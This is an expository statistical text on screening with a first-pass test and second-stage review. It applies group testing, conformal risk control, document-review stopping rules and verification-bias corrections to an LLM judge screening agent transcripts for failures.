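Sometimes an evaluator has to promise someone, such as a regulator or a court, that a screen catches at least a certain share of failures. McBee and colleagues used a model to calculate nomination cutoffs for gifted programmes that meet this kind of requirement. Without such a model, the evaluator needs a set of known failures for the judge to score, to see how many a given threshold would catch.

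Suppose the judge flags all 59 known failures. If its true sensitivity were 95% or lower, the probability of this happening would be at most 0.95^59, or 4.8%. Because that is below 5%, the evaluator can claim a sensitivity of at least 95% with 95% confidence. With 58 failures the probability would be 5.1%, which is just too high. The number of known failures needed for 95% confidence is about 3 divided by the share of failures one is willing to miss, which gives 60 for a sensitivity of 95% and 300 for 99%.

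The same calculation can set the threshold. If the evaluator sets it at the lowest score among the 59 known failures, they can be 95% confident that it catches at least 95% of all failures like those.

The guarantee doesn't limit how many transcripts the threshold will recall. In the running example, catching exactly 95% of failures requires about 2,150 examinations. But a threshold set at the lowest score among 59 known failures will usually be lower than necessary, and half the time it would recall more than about 4,250 transcripts. With a larger set, the evaluator can leave some known failures below the threshold while keeping the guarantee. With 124 known failures, two may fall below it, and the typical number recalled drops to about 3,350.

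The failures must also be independent and representative. If the 59 transcripts all come from three tasks, they may contain little more information than three failures. If a new version of the agent fails more subtly than the old one, a threshold set on the old failures does not guarantee any particular recall on the new ones.

### Conformal risk control

Angelopoulos, Bates and colleagues (2022), in *Conformal Risk Control*, give a method that needs fewer known failures but makes a weaker promise. It keeps the average loss below a chosen level α, whatever the distribution of scores. The user calculates R(t), the average loss on n known cases at threshold t, and picks the highest threshold for which

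n/(n + 1) × R(t) + B/(n + 1) ≤ α

where B is the largest possible loss on one case. If the known cases are failures, the loss is 1 for a missed failure and 0 for a caught one, so B is 1 and the condition becomes

(known failures missed + 1)/(n + 1) ≤ α

For an average miss rate of at most 5%, 19 known failures are enough if the threshold catches them all, because (0 + 1)/(19 + 1) is 5%. If the threshold is set at the lowest of the 19 scores, a new failure of the same kind is missed only if it scores lower than all of them. Each of the 20 failures is equally likely to have the lowest score, so this happens at most one time in 20.

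The 5% miss rate is an average over all the sets of 19 failures that the evaluator might have drawn. With 19 failures, there is a 38% chance that the sensitivity at the chosen threshold is below 95%. The stricter rule, which needs 59 failures, keeps that chance below 5%. A good average may be enough for an evaluator who sets thresholds for many separate screens, but probably not for one who has to vouch for a single screen.

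Angelopoulos and colleagues tested the method on images of gut polyps, where the loss was the share of a polyp's pixels that the model missed. They calibrated on 1,000 images with a target of 10% and repeated this with 1,000 random splits of the data. The average loss was 9.87%, with a standard deviation of 1.14 percentage points, so the loss must have exceeded 10% in many of the splits.

The method relies on two assumptions. The first is that known and new cases are exchangeable, which *Conformal Risk Control for Pulmonary Nodule Detection* (2024) explains informally as the known cases being a representative sample for the new one. The second is that the loss never increases as the threshold becomes more cautious. Missed failures meet this condition, since lowering the threshold can't cause more of them. The share of recalled cases that are false alarms can rise or fall as the threshold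 is lowered, and Angelopoulos and colleagues prove that the guarantee can fail badly for losses like that. *A Gentle Introduction to Conformal Prediction and Distribution-Free Uncertainty Quantification* (2021) points to another method, Learn then Test, for such losses.

Neither assumption concerns the quality of the first pass, so a poor judge can meet the target by flagging nearly everything. *Conformal Risk Training* (2025) compares three versions of a model that outlines tumours in images, all of which met their targets for missed tumour. The version whose training accounted for the threshold-setting step reduced the false-positive rate by 23–42% on average, depending on the target.

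### Stopping rules in document review

Lawyers face a similar problem when they have to hand over the relevant documents from a large collection. In technology-assisted review, software ranks the documents, people read from the top, and the software often updates the ranking as they go. The point where people stop reading acts as the threshold, even if there is no fixed one. The usual goal is to reach a target sensitivity, such as finding 80% of the relevant documents.

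*Certifying One-Phase Technology-Assisted Reviews* (Lewis, Yang and Frieder, 2021) shows that if a review stops once it has found 80% of the relevant documents in a random sample drawn beforehand, it will on average have found less than 80% of all relevant documents. Reviewers check the estimate repeatedly and stop the first time it reaches the target, which is more likely to happen when the estimate is too high by chance. In a simple case with a target of 50% and ten relevant documents in the sample, the expected sensitivity is about 45%.

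Their solution is to decide in advance how many of the sampled documents reviewers must reach. For a sensitivity of at least 80% with 95% confidence, the numbers are:

| Relevant documents in the sample | Number to reach before stopping | Share |
|---|---|---|
| 14 | 14 | 100% |
| 22 | 21 | 95% |
| 30 | 28 | 93% |
| 50 | 45 | 90% |
| 158 | 135 | 85% |
| 457 | 380 | 83% |

The 59-failure calculation is the same rule with a target of 95%. The older Target rule is another case of it. Reviewers draw documents at random until they have ten relevant ones, then read down the ranking until they have reached all ten. Its inventors claimed a sensitivity of 70% with 95% confidence. Lewis and colleagues calculate that nine relevant documents are enough for that, and that ten give a sensitivity of slightly over 74% at the same confidence. *Stopping Methods for Technology Assisted Reviews based on Point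 Processes* (2023) extends the original proof to other targets and confidence levels.

A small sample takes less reading to collect but often increases the total reading, because one relevant document far down the ranking can keep the review going for a long time. Lewis and colleagues simulated reviews of nine topics in a collection of about 160,000 news articles. For one topic, the worst of 100 simulated reviews required 14 times as much reading with 14 relevant documents in the sample as with 30. For another, a review with 14 relevant documents in the sample continued to batch 759 of 805. The smallest sample required the least total reading for articles about Algeria. These were so rare that finding each one for the random sample meant reading about 410 irrelevant documents, and so easy to rank that the review found them all within 32 batches.

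A sensitivity target can also require more reading than the final decision needs. *Confidence-Based Stopping Methods for Systematic Reviews* (Fletcher and Stevenson, 2026) compared stopping rules on 135 questions from medical reviews of diagnostic tests. One version of each question was whether the test's sensitivity was above 75%. The paper's own rule, Confidence Boundary, stops when the 95% confidence interval for the test's sensitivity lies entirely on one side of 75%. The other rules included Target with five documents; SCAL, which estimates the number of relevant documents and here aimed to find 70% of them; and Knee, which stops when new relevant documents become much less frequent.

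| Stopping rule | Relevant documents found | Reading saved | Same conclusion as with all the evidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Target | 99.9% | 33% | 99.7% |
| SCAL | 98% | 60% | 100% |
| Knee | 91% | 75% | 98% |
| Confidence Boundary | 42% | 74% | 93% |

Confidence Boundary usually reached the right conclusion after finding fewer than half of the relevant documents, which supports the argument that a fixed target can be wasteful. But Knee saved just as much reading and was right more often. On a second question, whether the test's false-positive rate was below 10%, Confidence Boundary saved more reading than Knee (85% compared with 75%) but agreed with the full evidence slightly less often (97% of the time compared with 99%). Neither rule would suit an evaluator who needs to find the individual failures.

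### Known failures that the screen found

All these guarantees require known failures that someone found without using the judge's scores. Random sampling provides them, but at a prevalence of 2% an evaluator would have to read about 2,900 transcripts to find 59 failures. That may be worthwhile if the judge will screen many similar batches, but hardly if it will screen only one batch of 10,000 transcripts.

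The 160 failures that reviewers have already confirmed can't be used to measure the judge's sensitivity, because reviewers saw only transcripts that scored at least 1.645. At that threshold the judge catches all 160 by definition, so any 59 of them would appear to prove a sensitivity of at least 95%, when it is really 80%.

The error gets worse if the evaluator uses these failures to choose a new threshold. Suppose the evaluator accepts losing 5% of failures and raises the threshold until the screen catches 152 of the 160. The new threshold is about 1.78, which reduces the number of examinations from 650 to about 520. The screen now catches 152 of the 200 failures, or 76%, but the evaluator believes it catches 95%. If the evaluator does this again on the next batch, using only the failures found at the new threshold, the sensitivity falls to about 72%, and the evaluator still calculates 95%.

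## Testing cases in groups

The screens described so far give every case its own first test. When failures are rare, screening can require fewer tests if it uses what statisticians call group testing, where one test covers a pool of mixed samples. *The Detection of Defective Members of Large Populations* (Dorfman, 1943) proposed this for the syphilis test that the US government gave to men called up for military service. A negative result clears every man in the pool, and after a positive result the laboratory tests each man's blood separately. The pooled test is the first pass, and everyone in a positive pool is recalled.

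Suppose that each case is a failure with probability p, independently of the others, and that the tests never err. A pool of k cases contains no failures with probability (1 − p)^k. Each case accounts for 1/k of a pooled test, and needs its own test with probability 1 − (1 − p)^k. The expected number of tests per case is therefore

1/k + 1 − (1 − p)^k

Larger pools spread the first test over more cases but are more likely to contain a failure. When p is small, the formula is close to 1/k + kp, which is lowest at k = 1/√p, or about seven at a prevalence of 2%. The exact formula gives a pool size of eight, with 0.274 tests per case. For 10,000 cases, this requires 1,250 pooled tests, of which about 187 are positive, and about 1,490 individual tests, for a total of about 2,740 tests instead of 10,000.

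Dorfman calculated the best pool size for a range of prevalences:

| Prevalence | Best pool size | Tests needed, as a share of individual testing |
|---|---|---|
| 1% | 11 | 20% |
| 2% | 8 | 27% |
| 5% | 5 | 43% |
| 10% | 4 | 59% |
| 20% | 3 | 82% |
| 30% | 3 | 99% |

Above about 31%, pooling takes more tests than it saves.

### Dilution

A failure has to be detected twice, first in the pool and then on its own, so the multiplication rule applies. The pooled test is often less sensitive than the individual test, because mixing a positive sample with negative ones dilutes what the test detects. Dorfman set this problem aside because syphilis tests gave positive results even at great dilutions.

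Laboratories measured the effect of dilution during the COVID-19 pandemic. The standard test, PCR, copies viral genetic material in repeated cycles, roughly doubling it each time, until there is enough to detect. The number of cycles this takes is the sample's Ct value, so a high Ct means little virus. Diluting a sample eightfold should add three cycles, because three doublings multiply the material by eight.

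Burtniak, Hedley and colleagues (2023), in *Dorfman pooling enhances SARS-CoV-2 large-scale community testing efficiency*, made pools that each contained exactly one known positive sample. They treated samples with a Ct above 30 as weak positives.

| Pool size | Positive pools detected | Sensitivity (95% confidence interval) | Sensitivity for weak positives |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 45 of 47 | 96% (86–99.5%) | 83% |
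| 4 | 46 of 47 | 98% (89–99.9%) | 92% |
| 6 | 46 of 47 | 98% (89–99.9%) | 93% |
| 8 | 46 of 47 | 98% (89–99.9%) | 92% |
| 16 | 31 of 37 | 84% (68–94%) | 40% |
| 32 | 31 of 38 | 82% (66–92%) | 30% |

Pools of up to eight lost little sensitivity, and no pool size missed a sample with a Ct below 30. Other estimates vary. *Statistical modeling and evaluation of the impact of multiplicity classification thresholds* cites a study that found sensitivities of 93%, 91% and 81% for pools of 5, 10 and 50. *Test Groups, Not Individuals*, a review, cites an experiment in which pools of 32 missed 10% of positives. The results probably depend heavily on how many weak positives each study included.

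Dilution is the biggest problem at low prevalence, where pooling would save the most tests. Burtniak and colleagues calculate that the most efficient pool size is 16 at a prevalence of 0.4% and 32 at 0.1%, but pools this large miss the most weak positives.

The largest set of results comes from a hospital laboratory in Jerusalem and is reported in *Lessons from applied large-scale pooling of 133,816 SARS-CoV-2 RT-PCR tests* (Barak, Ben-Ami and colleagues, 2021). Over five months, the laboratory tested samples in pools of eight and five, using 76% fewer tests than individual testing would have needed. In pools of eight with a single positive sample, the average Ct rose by 2.9 cycles, almost exactly as predicted. To look for missed infections, the laboratory individually retested 1,109 samples from negative pools and found one positive. At that rate, the negative pools of eight would have contained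 about 96 missed positives, compared with 1,993 found. That gives a sensitivity of about 95%, but the estimate is very uncertain because it is based on one positive, and the true sensitivity could be below 80%.

### A lower threshold for pools

A laboratory can compensate for dilution by setting a lower threshold for a positive result in pools than in individual samples. Dorfman described a version of this for chemicals. Testing a pool of n batches for an impurity gives the average level across the batches. Retesting every pool whose average exceeds 1/n of the permitted level ensures that no bad batch gets through, even if the other batches are pure. However, many of the retested pools will contain no bad batch. A higher threshold avoids some of these retests but lets an occasional bad batch through.

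For PCR, accepting a weaker signal means allowing more cycles. Costa, Sato and colleagues (2021), in *Adjusting the Cut-Off and Maximum Pool Size in RT-qPCR Pool Testing*, raise the cut-off for a pool of k samples by

ln k / ln γ

where γ is the factor by which each cycle multiplies the viral material. Perfect doubling would make γ equal to 2, but they used a cautious value of 1.46, based on tests in their own laboratory. This adds 2.9 cycles for a pool of three and 5.5 for a pool of eight. One sample in their study had a Ct of 35.4 on its own and 40.5 in a pool of eight, so the usual cut-off of 37 would have missed it.

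The equipment limits how far the threshold can move. In that laboratory, signals beyond 41 cycles were unreliable, so it could pool at most four samples if it wanted to detect every sample with an individual Ct of up to 37. It could pool up to 20 if it was willing to miss samples with an individual Ct above 33.

A lower threshold produces more false alarms, each of which leads to k individual tests. At a prevalence of 2% with pools of eight, a false-alarm rate of 5% among clean pools raises the number of tests per case from 0.27 to 0.32. In Jerusalem, where the threshold was deliberately permissive, 4–5% of the positive pools contained no sample that tested positive individually. These pools used fewer than 900 of the laboratory's 32,466 tests.

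### Failures that cluster

The formula for the number of tests assumes that failures are spread independently across pools. If they cluster, fewer pools contain failures, and fewer cases need individual tests. In the extreme case, 200 failures among 10,000 cases would fill 25 pools of eight. The screen would then need 1,250 pooled tests and 200 individual ones. That total of 1,450 is about half the 2,740 needed when failures are independent.

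Infections were somewhat clustered in Jerusalem, where samples arrived in batches from places such as colleges and nursing homes, and the laboratory often pooled family members and roommates together. Of the pools of eight, 9.3% tested positive, compared with the 12.8% expected if infections had been independent. The laboratory screened 4.6 samples per test instead of the predicted 4.0. Changes in prevalence over the five months probably also contributed to the clustering.

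Clustering also reduces the losses from dilution. A strongly positive sample triggers individual tests for its whole pool, and these can reveal weak positives that the pooled test would have missed if they had been the only positives in the pool. Barak and colleagues call these weak positives "hitchhikers". Burtniak and colleagues put only one positive sample in each pool, so their figures probably overstate the losses in a laboratory where infected people's samples arrive together.

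Wan, Zhang and Frazier (2021), in *Correlation Improves Group Testing*, show that pooling related samples raises sensitivity under fairly general conditions. However, it sometimes takes more tests than pooling at random, because the laboratory detects more positive pools and has to retest their members. The researchers recommend judging a scheme by the number of infections found per test, which pooling related samples also increases under similar conditions. In their simulation of an epidemic among 10,000 people with a fixed supply of tests, pooling samples by household reduced infections from about 3,200 to 2,500.

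Clustering also distorts estimates of prevalence. If x out of n pools test positive, and failures are independent, the estimated prevalence is

1 − (1 − x/n)^(1/k)

For Jerusalem's pools of eight, the formula gives 1.2%, but the individual tests found that 1.7% of the samples were positive. For the pools of five, it gives 4.9%, compared with 5.8% found. Both estimates are too low because the formula calculates few infections from a small number of positive pools, when many of those pools contained several.

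### Judges that read several cases at once

The nearest equivalent for transcripts is to put several in one prompt and have the judge give a verdict on each. A blood test costs the same for a pool of eight as for one person, but a judge still has to process all eight transcripts, so the savings come only from sharing the instructions.

Suppose the instructions take 2,000 tokens, the units of text that models process and providers charge for. Putting eight items in each prompt reduces the tokens needed per 50-token comment from 2,050 to 300, a saving of 85%. For a 20,000-token transcript, the number falls from 22,000 to 20,250, a saving of 8%. Asking only whether a batch contains any failure, then having the judge reread each transcript in the positive batches, would use more tokens than judging every transcript separately, because the judge would process all the transcripts once and about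 15% of them again.

Caching further reduces the advantage of batching. *Judged in Company* (Xie and Alanwar, 2026) notes that Anthropic and OpenAI charge at most a tenth of the normal price for instructions that their newer models have already stored. In the example, judging transcripts one at a time would then cost the equivalent of 20,200 tokens each, slightly less than judging them in batches of eight without caching.

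Batching also changes the verdicts. Xie and Alanwar asked five fairly small models to judge 2,000 social-media comments for harm and 2,000 student answers for correctness, with 25 items per prompt. Moving the items into different random batches changed 11–22% of the decisions, compared with 4–8% for rewording the instructions or renaming the item labels. Four larger models were less sensitive, but changing the batches still changed 6–15% of their decisions. Smaller batches helped only a little. With five items per prompt, 9–16% of the small models' decisions differed from those they made on single items.

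Standard accuracy checks barely detect this. Some scores rose and others fell, but the small models ranked harmful comments above harmless ones, and correct answers above wrong ones, almost as well in batches as individually. Xie and Alanwar also show why many decisions can change when scores move only slightly. In their statistical model, a change of batch that accounts for 1% of the variation in scores reverses 4.5% of decisions when the threshold is at the median.

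Both the other items in a batch and the judge's own earlier verdicts affect its decision on an item. When Xie and Alanwar replaced only the earlier verdicts with those from another batch, 7–23% of decisions changed. When they replaced only the other items' text, 9–26% changed. A majority vote over nine orderings of the same batch required nine times the computation and left more than half of the disagreements between batches unresolved.

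Batching can move the effective recall threshold, although a changed verdict may still be correct. Gemma-4 flagged 49% of comments when it judged them one at a time and 31% when it judged them in batches, while Qwen3-4B flagged 58% and 60%. There is no general correction like the one for PCR, so an evaluator who uses batches should set the threshold on known cases judged in batches of the same size. The evaluator should also spread those cases over many prompts, because verdicts from the same prompt are not independent.

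The best batch size depends on the model. Fagerberg, Sallander and colleagues (2026), in *Batch Size Effects on Mid‐2025 State‐of‐the‐Art Large Language Model Performance*, had four models select relevant studies from 790 abstracts, of which 93 were relevant. Gemini 2.5 Pro found at least 98% of them at every batch size, even with all 790 abstracts in one prompt. GPT-5 mini found 99% in batches of 100, 88% in batches of 200 and only 48% in batches of 400. Gemini 2.5 Flash found 85% when it read abstracts one at a time, its worst result, and 98% in batches of 200. These results come from a single medical topic, and newer models have since overtaken the ones tested.

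Evaluators also batch the criteria they apply to a single case. *From Judgment Quality to Downstream Utility* (2026) found that checking several criteria together lowered accuracy in seven of eight settings and made the smaller of two judges more likely to mark a criterion as met. The loss can be much larger when judges check agents' work. In *Can LLM-as-a-Judge Reliably Verify Rubrics in Agentic Scenarios?* (2026), checking five criteria per call instead of one lowered several judges' overall scores on coding tasks by 20 to 35 points. On research tasks, batches of up to four lowered scores by at most 6.5 points.

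None of these studies put several complete agent transcripts in one prompt. Larger batches also make prompts longer, so the results do not separate the effect of more items from that of more text. Batching saves little when transcripts are long, so there is little reason to risk either effect.

### Screening whole task categories

An evaluator can also group transcripts by task, read a few from each group, and read the rest of a group only if those few contain a failure. In the other groups, most transcripts go unread, and any failures among them are missed.

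Suppose the 10,000 transcripts fall into 50 categories of 200, and reviewers, who never err, begin with 20 random transcripts from each. The results depend on where the 200 failures are:

| Distribution of the 200 failures | Transcripts read | Failures found |
|---|---|---|
| 40 in each of four categories, and one in each of 40 others | about 2,430 | about 163 |
| Four in every category | about 4,120 | about 69 |

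In the first case, the screen almost always flags the four bad categories. In the second, it flags about a third of the categories and finds fewer than the 82 failures reviewers would find by reading the same number of randomly chosen transcripts. Even in the first case, it finds only about four of the 40 isolated failures, so its results will make the problem look more concentrated than it is.

Mehta, Malinovsky and colleagues (2022), in *Using group testing in a two-phase epidemiologic design*, tested a similar design for finding which of 15,000 antibodies differ in frequency between people with and without a disease. They first tested pooled samples for every antibody, then tested individuals only for antibodies that showed some sign of a difference. In a simulation with 1,000 people and pools of five, this took 4.8 million tests, compared with 15 million for testing everyone individually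 and 8.7 million for Dorfman's scheme. It found 86% of the real differences, about the same as individual testing, with slightly more false alarms.

The first phase was deliberately lenient. An antibody went forward if a difference at least as large as the one observed would arise by chance less than 30% of the time, compared with the usual threshold of 5%. Tightening the threshold to 10% reduced the number of tests to 3.7 million, but the share of real differences found fell to 83%. An evaluator screening task categories can be lenient in the same way by reading more transcripts from each category at the start. Reading 40 per category instead of 20 raises the chance of flagging a category that contains a single failure from 10% to 20%, but doubles the initial reading to 2,000 transcripts.

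## Measuring misses by examining a sample of unrecalled cases

An evaluator cannot tell how many failures the judge missed from the 160 that reviewers have confirmed, because the judge flagged all of them. Sensitivity calculated from the flagged transcripts alone will always be 100%. Epidemiologists call this error verification bias. Removing it requires examining some of the unrecalled cases and weighting them correctly.

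### Correcting for verification bias

*Verification Bias* (Alonzo, 2014) shows what happens without the weighting. Suppose 100 of 1,000 patients are ill, and a test has a sensitivity of 80% and a specificity of 90%. Doctors check the diagnosis of all 170 patients who test positive, but only a tenth of the 830 who test negative. They find 80 ill patients in the first group and two in the second, so the test's sensitivity appears to be 80 out of 82, or 98%. Its specificity appears to be only 47%, because the count leaves out most of the healthy people who tested negative.

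Begg and Greenes published the standard correction in 1983. It treats the examined cases in each group as representative of the whole group:

corrected sensitivity = N₁r₁ / (N₁r₁ + N₀r₀)

Here N₁ and N₀ are the numbers of flagged and unrecalled cases, and r₁ and r₀ are the shares of examined cases in each group that are failures. Suppose reviewers pick 500 of the unrecalled transcripts at random and find two failures.

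| | Examined, failure | Examined, sound | Not examined | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Flagged | 160 | 490 | 0 | 650 |
| Unrecalled | 2 | 498 | 8,850 | 9,350 |

The uncorrected sensitivity is 160/162, or 99%. Two failures in a sample of 500 is a rate of 0.4%, which implies about 37 missed failures among all 9,350 unrecalled transcripts. The corrected sensitivity is therefore 160/197, or 81%. The same correction raises the specificity from 50% to 95%.

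The correction works only if, among cases with the same first-pass result, the chance of being examined does not depend on whether the case is a failure. Statisticians then call the absent verdicts "missing at random". A random draw guarantees this, but many medical studies rely on whichever patients doctors sent for the definitive test. Arifin and Yusof (2025) note in *Correcting for partial verification bias in diagnostic accuracy studies* that the assumption fails if clinicians withhold the test because of what they can tell about the patient's condition.

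In one of Alonzo's examples, 487 patients came to a hospital with chest pain. An ultrasound test of the heart was positive for 80 of them and negative for 407. Doctors then checked the arteries of 50 of the positives and 28 of the negatives with angiography, an invasive X-ray examination. The uncorrected sensitivity was 74%, and the Begg and Greenes correction reduced it to 24%. Of the 28 negatives checked, 15 had diseased arteries, and the correction assumes that the same proportion of the other 379 did. But doctors presumably chose those 28 because they had other reasons to suspect disease, in which case 24% is too low.

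Alonzo also describes a method by Kosinski and Barnhart that considers every combination the missing verdicts could take, without making any assumption about them. For the chest-pain study, this allows any sensitivity between 10% and 83%. The range is wide because doctors checked fewer than half of the patients and did not choose them at random.

Evaluators can avoid this problem by choosing transcripts with a random number generator, but reviewers also have to finish every transcript chosen. *The protocols for the 10/66 dementia research group population-based research programme* warns that people with probable dementia are particularly likely to refuse the second examination, or to move away or die before it. If reviewers give up on the longest or most confusing transcripts, and failures are more common among those, the estimate will be too low in the same way.

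### How little a small sample reveals

The corrected estimate of 81% is close to the true 80%, but that is partly luck. With 40 missed failures among the 9,350 unrecalled transcripts, random samples of 500 would give results like these:

| Failures in the sample | Chance of this result | Estimated missed failures | Estimated sensitivity |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 11% | 0 | 100% |
| 1 | 25% | 19 | 90% |
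| 2 | 28% | 37 | 81% |
| 3 | 20% | 56 | 74% |
| 4 | 10% | 75 | 68% |
| 5 or more | 6% | 94 or more | 63% or less |

An evaluator who finds two failures can be 95% confident only that there are between about 5 and 135 missed failures in total, so the judge's sensitivity could be anywhere from 54% to 97%. These limits come from the exact binomial distribution. The usual approximation, 1.96 standard errors on either side of the estimate, is inaccurate with such small counts and gives a lower limit below zero and an upper limit of only 89 missed failures.

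Medical researchers have the same difficulty, because a good screen leaves few false negatives to find. Cronin and Vickers (2008), in *Statistical methods to correct for verification bias in diagnostic studies are inadequate*, give an example in which 400 patients have normal scans and doctors biopsy 40 of them. The corrected sensitivity of the scan is 77% if two of the 40 have cancer, and 87% if only one does. They also reworked a published study of a test for human papillomavirus, the main cause of cervical cancer, which reported a corrected sensitivity of 100% because the definitive examination found no missed cases. Finding one missed case would have reduced the figure to 70%.

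The usual ways of calculating a confidence interval can't be trusted here either. A common one is the bootstrap, which repeatedly draws new samples from the data already collected to see how much the result varies. If the data contain no missed cases, the new samples won't contain any either. Cronin and Vickers simulated studies of 5,000 people in which a tenth had the definitive test. Bootstrap intervals for the screening test's overall accuracy should have contained the true value 95% of the time, but did so only 77% of the time.

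The estimate of missed failures becomes more precise only slowly as the sample grows. If the true number is 40, the standard error is about 27 with a sample of 500 unrecalled transcripts, 12 with 2,000, and 7 with 4,000. These figures assume that the reviewers make no mistakes. If they wrongly marked 1% of the sound transcripts in a sample of 500 as failures, they would add about five false misses to the two real ones.

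Even if a sample contains no failures, other unrecalled cases may still be failures. The calculation is the same as for the 59 known failures that guaranteed a sensitivity of 95%. If n sampled cases contain no failures, one can be 95% confident that the elusion rate is at most about 3/n (the "rule of three"). For a sample of 500, that limit is 0.6%, or 56 missed failures, so the sensitivity is at least 74%.

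To claim a sensitivity of 90% when the screen has found 160 failures, the evaluator has to rule out 18 or more missed failures, which takes a sample of about 1,430 unrecalled transcripts with no failures in it. A claim of 95% takes about 2,650, more than a quarter of the unrecalled transcripts. The judge in the example would almost certainly fail both tests, because samples that large would include some of its 40 missed failures.

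### Sampling by first-pass score

Reviewers can get more from the same number of examinations by using the judge's scores. If the scores are any good, missed failures are more common just below the recall threshold than far below it. The evaluator can divide the unrecalled transcripts into groups by score, which statisticians call strata, and examine a different share of each. With the normally distributed scores assumed earlier, and a threshold of 1.645, three such groups would look like this:

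| First-pass score | Unrecalled transcripts | Missed failures | Proportional sample | Optimal sample | Weight in the optimal sample |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.0 to 1.645 | 1,091 | 26 | 58 | 179 | 6.1 |
| 0.5 to 1.0 | 1,478 | 9 | 79 | 123 | 12.0 |
| Below 0.5 | 6,781 | 5 | 363 | 198 | 34.2 |

Reviewers examine a different share of each group, so each sampled transcript has to count for the number of transcripts it represents, which is the inverse of its probability of being sampled. In the top group, reviewers examine 179 of 1,091 transcripts, so each failure they find there counts as 6.1 failures. Each failure in the middle group counts as 12.0. If they find four failures in the top group, one in the middle and none at the bottom, the estimate is 4 × 6.1 + 1 × 12.0, or about 36 missed failures.

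The optimal sample comes from a standard rule, which makes the number examined in each group proportional to

N × √(p(1 − p))

where N is the size of the group and p is its failure rate. The bottom group gets the most examinations although it contains the fewest failures, because even a small error in its rate applies to 6,781 transcripts. In the example, the optimal sample reduces the standard error from 27 to 20. Matching that with a simple random sample would take about 860 examinations instead of 500. Dividing the 500 in proportion to the size of each group makes almost no difference. The catch is that the evaluator does not know the failure rates in advance, and has to guess them or estimate them from a pilot sample.

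Concentrating the sample even more heavily near the threshold, where most of the missed failures are, can make the estimate less reliable. Suppose reviewers examine 400 transcripts from the top group, 80 from the middle and only 20 from the bottom. They will usually find no failures in the bottom group and estimate a sensitivity of around 82%. But about one time in 70, one of the 20 will be a failure, which will count as 339 missed failures and lower the estimated sensitivity to about 30%. The estimated number of missed failures would be right on average over many repetitions, but its standard error is 43, much larger than for a simple random sample. An evaluator who dismisses the one failure as a fluke is in effect assuming that the bottom group has no failures, which the 20 examinations were supposed to check.

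A survey of mental illness in Verona shows how much can depend on the lowest group. *Two-phase epidemiological surveys in psychiatric research* (Dunn, Pickles and colleagues, 1999) describes the survey, in which 1,558 people filled in a short questionnaire about their symptoms and interviewers then made full diagnoses of 250 of them.

| Questionnaire score | People interviewed | Found to be ill | Weight | Estimated number ill |
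|---|---|---|---|---|
| Low | 60 | 27 | 17.48 | 472 |
| Medium | 48 | 34 | 4.94 | 168 |
| High | 142 | 119 | 1.92 | 228 |

The estimated prevalence is 56%, and more than half of the estimated cases come from just 27 people with low scores. Each of those 27 moves the estimate by about one percentage point. If the researchers had assumed that nobody with a low score was ill, they would have estimated 25%. The questionnaire was also a poor screen in this population, with a sensitivity of only 18% when Dunn and colleagues set the threshold between scores of 6 and 7.

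The weights also affect the confidence interval. Some statistical software treats a person with a weight of 17.48 as if interviewers had seen 17.48 identical people. In the Verona survey, this gave a 95% interval of 53–58% for the prevalence, when the correct one was 47–64%. Dunn and colleagues also recommend calculating the weights from the share of cases that interviewers examined, not the share they planned to examine.

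Some surveys don't examine the lowest-risk group and count everyone in it as healthy. Dunn and colleagues think researchers have sometimes done this where it was not credible, although they accept that full marks on a memory test might rule out dementia. *The Incidence of Dementia in England and Wales* examined a sample of the people who had passed the first test and found that a small proportion had dementia. It notes that similar studies in Rotterdam and France had assumed there were none. Its estimates were still broadly comparable with earlier ones, so the assumption may do little harm when the first test is good.

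It did more harm in a study of the PSA blood test for prostate cancer, in which doctors biopsied about a tenth of the men. According to Cronin and Vickers, the study appears to have found no cancers among men under 60 with PSA levels below 0.9, so its corrected sensitivity at that level was 100%. Finding just one would have reduced it to about 80%. Based on a trial that biopsied men regardless of PSA level, Cronin and Vickers suggest that the group of about 2,300 men probably contained well over 100 cancers.

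### How to divide the examinations

In the example so far, reviewers examine every flagged transcript because the aim is to find failures. An evaluator who only wants to know how good the judge is can estimate how many flagged transcripts are failures from a moderate sample, and have reviewers use the rest of their time on the unrecalled ones. The table compares three ways of dividing 1,150 examinations between the two groups, with random sampling within each.

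| Division | Flagged | Unrecalled | Failures found, on average | Standard error of the sensitivity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All flagged transcripts, then the rest | 650 | 500 | 162 | 10.6 points |
| In proportion to group size | 75 | 1,075 | 23 | 7.6 points |
| Best for estimating sensitivity | 118 | 1,032 | 33 | 7.5 points |

Examining every flagged transcript finds about five times as many failures as the best division for measurement, but estimates the judge's sensitivity less precisely. The best division is only slightly more precise than a proportional one. McNamee (2002), in *Optimal designs of two‐stage studies for estimation of sensitivity, specificity*, likewise concludes that proportional sampling is usually close to the best for estimating sensitivity when the condition is rare.

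Irwig, Glasziou and colleagues (1994), in *Efficient study designs to assess the accuracy of screening tests*, used the formulas of Begg and Greenes to work out the best way to divide examinations between people who test positive and people who test negative. For a test with a sensitivity of 70% and a specificity of 99%, and a disease that affects 1% of people, they recommend that 6.2% of the people examined should have tested positive. Sampling both groups at the same rate would make it 1.7%. The recommended division requires 11% fewer examinations in total. The saving rises to about 50% when the sensitivity is 30%, and is negligible when it is above 80%. An evaluator with a sensitive judge can therefore sample both groups at the same rate and lose very little efficiency.

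Often every flagged case must be examined, sometimes for ethical reasons, since people who screen positive may need treatment. Shrout and Newman (1989), in *Design of two-phase prevalence surveys of rare disorders*, worked out the best design for a survey with this constraint and a fixed budget. *Two-Phase Sampling for Simultaneous Prevalence Estimation and Case Detection* (2004) proposes a compromise that formally combines the goals of finding cases and counting them, by assigning different notional costs to examining people who are ill and people who are not. One version found about as many cases as Shrout and Newman's design, and a larger share of the people it examined were ill.

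An evaluator choosing between several judges can save examinations by rejecting some judges early. Wruck, Yiannoutsos and Hughes (2006), in *A sequential design to estimate sensitivity and specificity*, propose estimating the specificity first, and the sensitivity only if the specificity is high enough. In most of the situations they considered, this compared favourably with a design of fixed size. This order makes sense because specificity takes far fewer examinations to estimate. In the example, examining 100 flagged transcripts estimates the specificity to within about half a percentage point, while examining 500 unrecalled ones leaves the sensitivity very uncertain.

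An evaluator who only wants to count failures may not need a first pass. Reviewers could examine a random sample of all 10,000 transcripts and scale up the number of failures they find. With 1,150 examinations, this gives a standard error of 39 failures, compared with 27 if they examine the 650 flagged transcripts and 500 others. A random sample would need almost 2,200 examinations to be equally precise. Using the judge therefore saves about 1,000 examinations, which is worthwhile if judging a transcript costs less than about a tenth as much as examining one.

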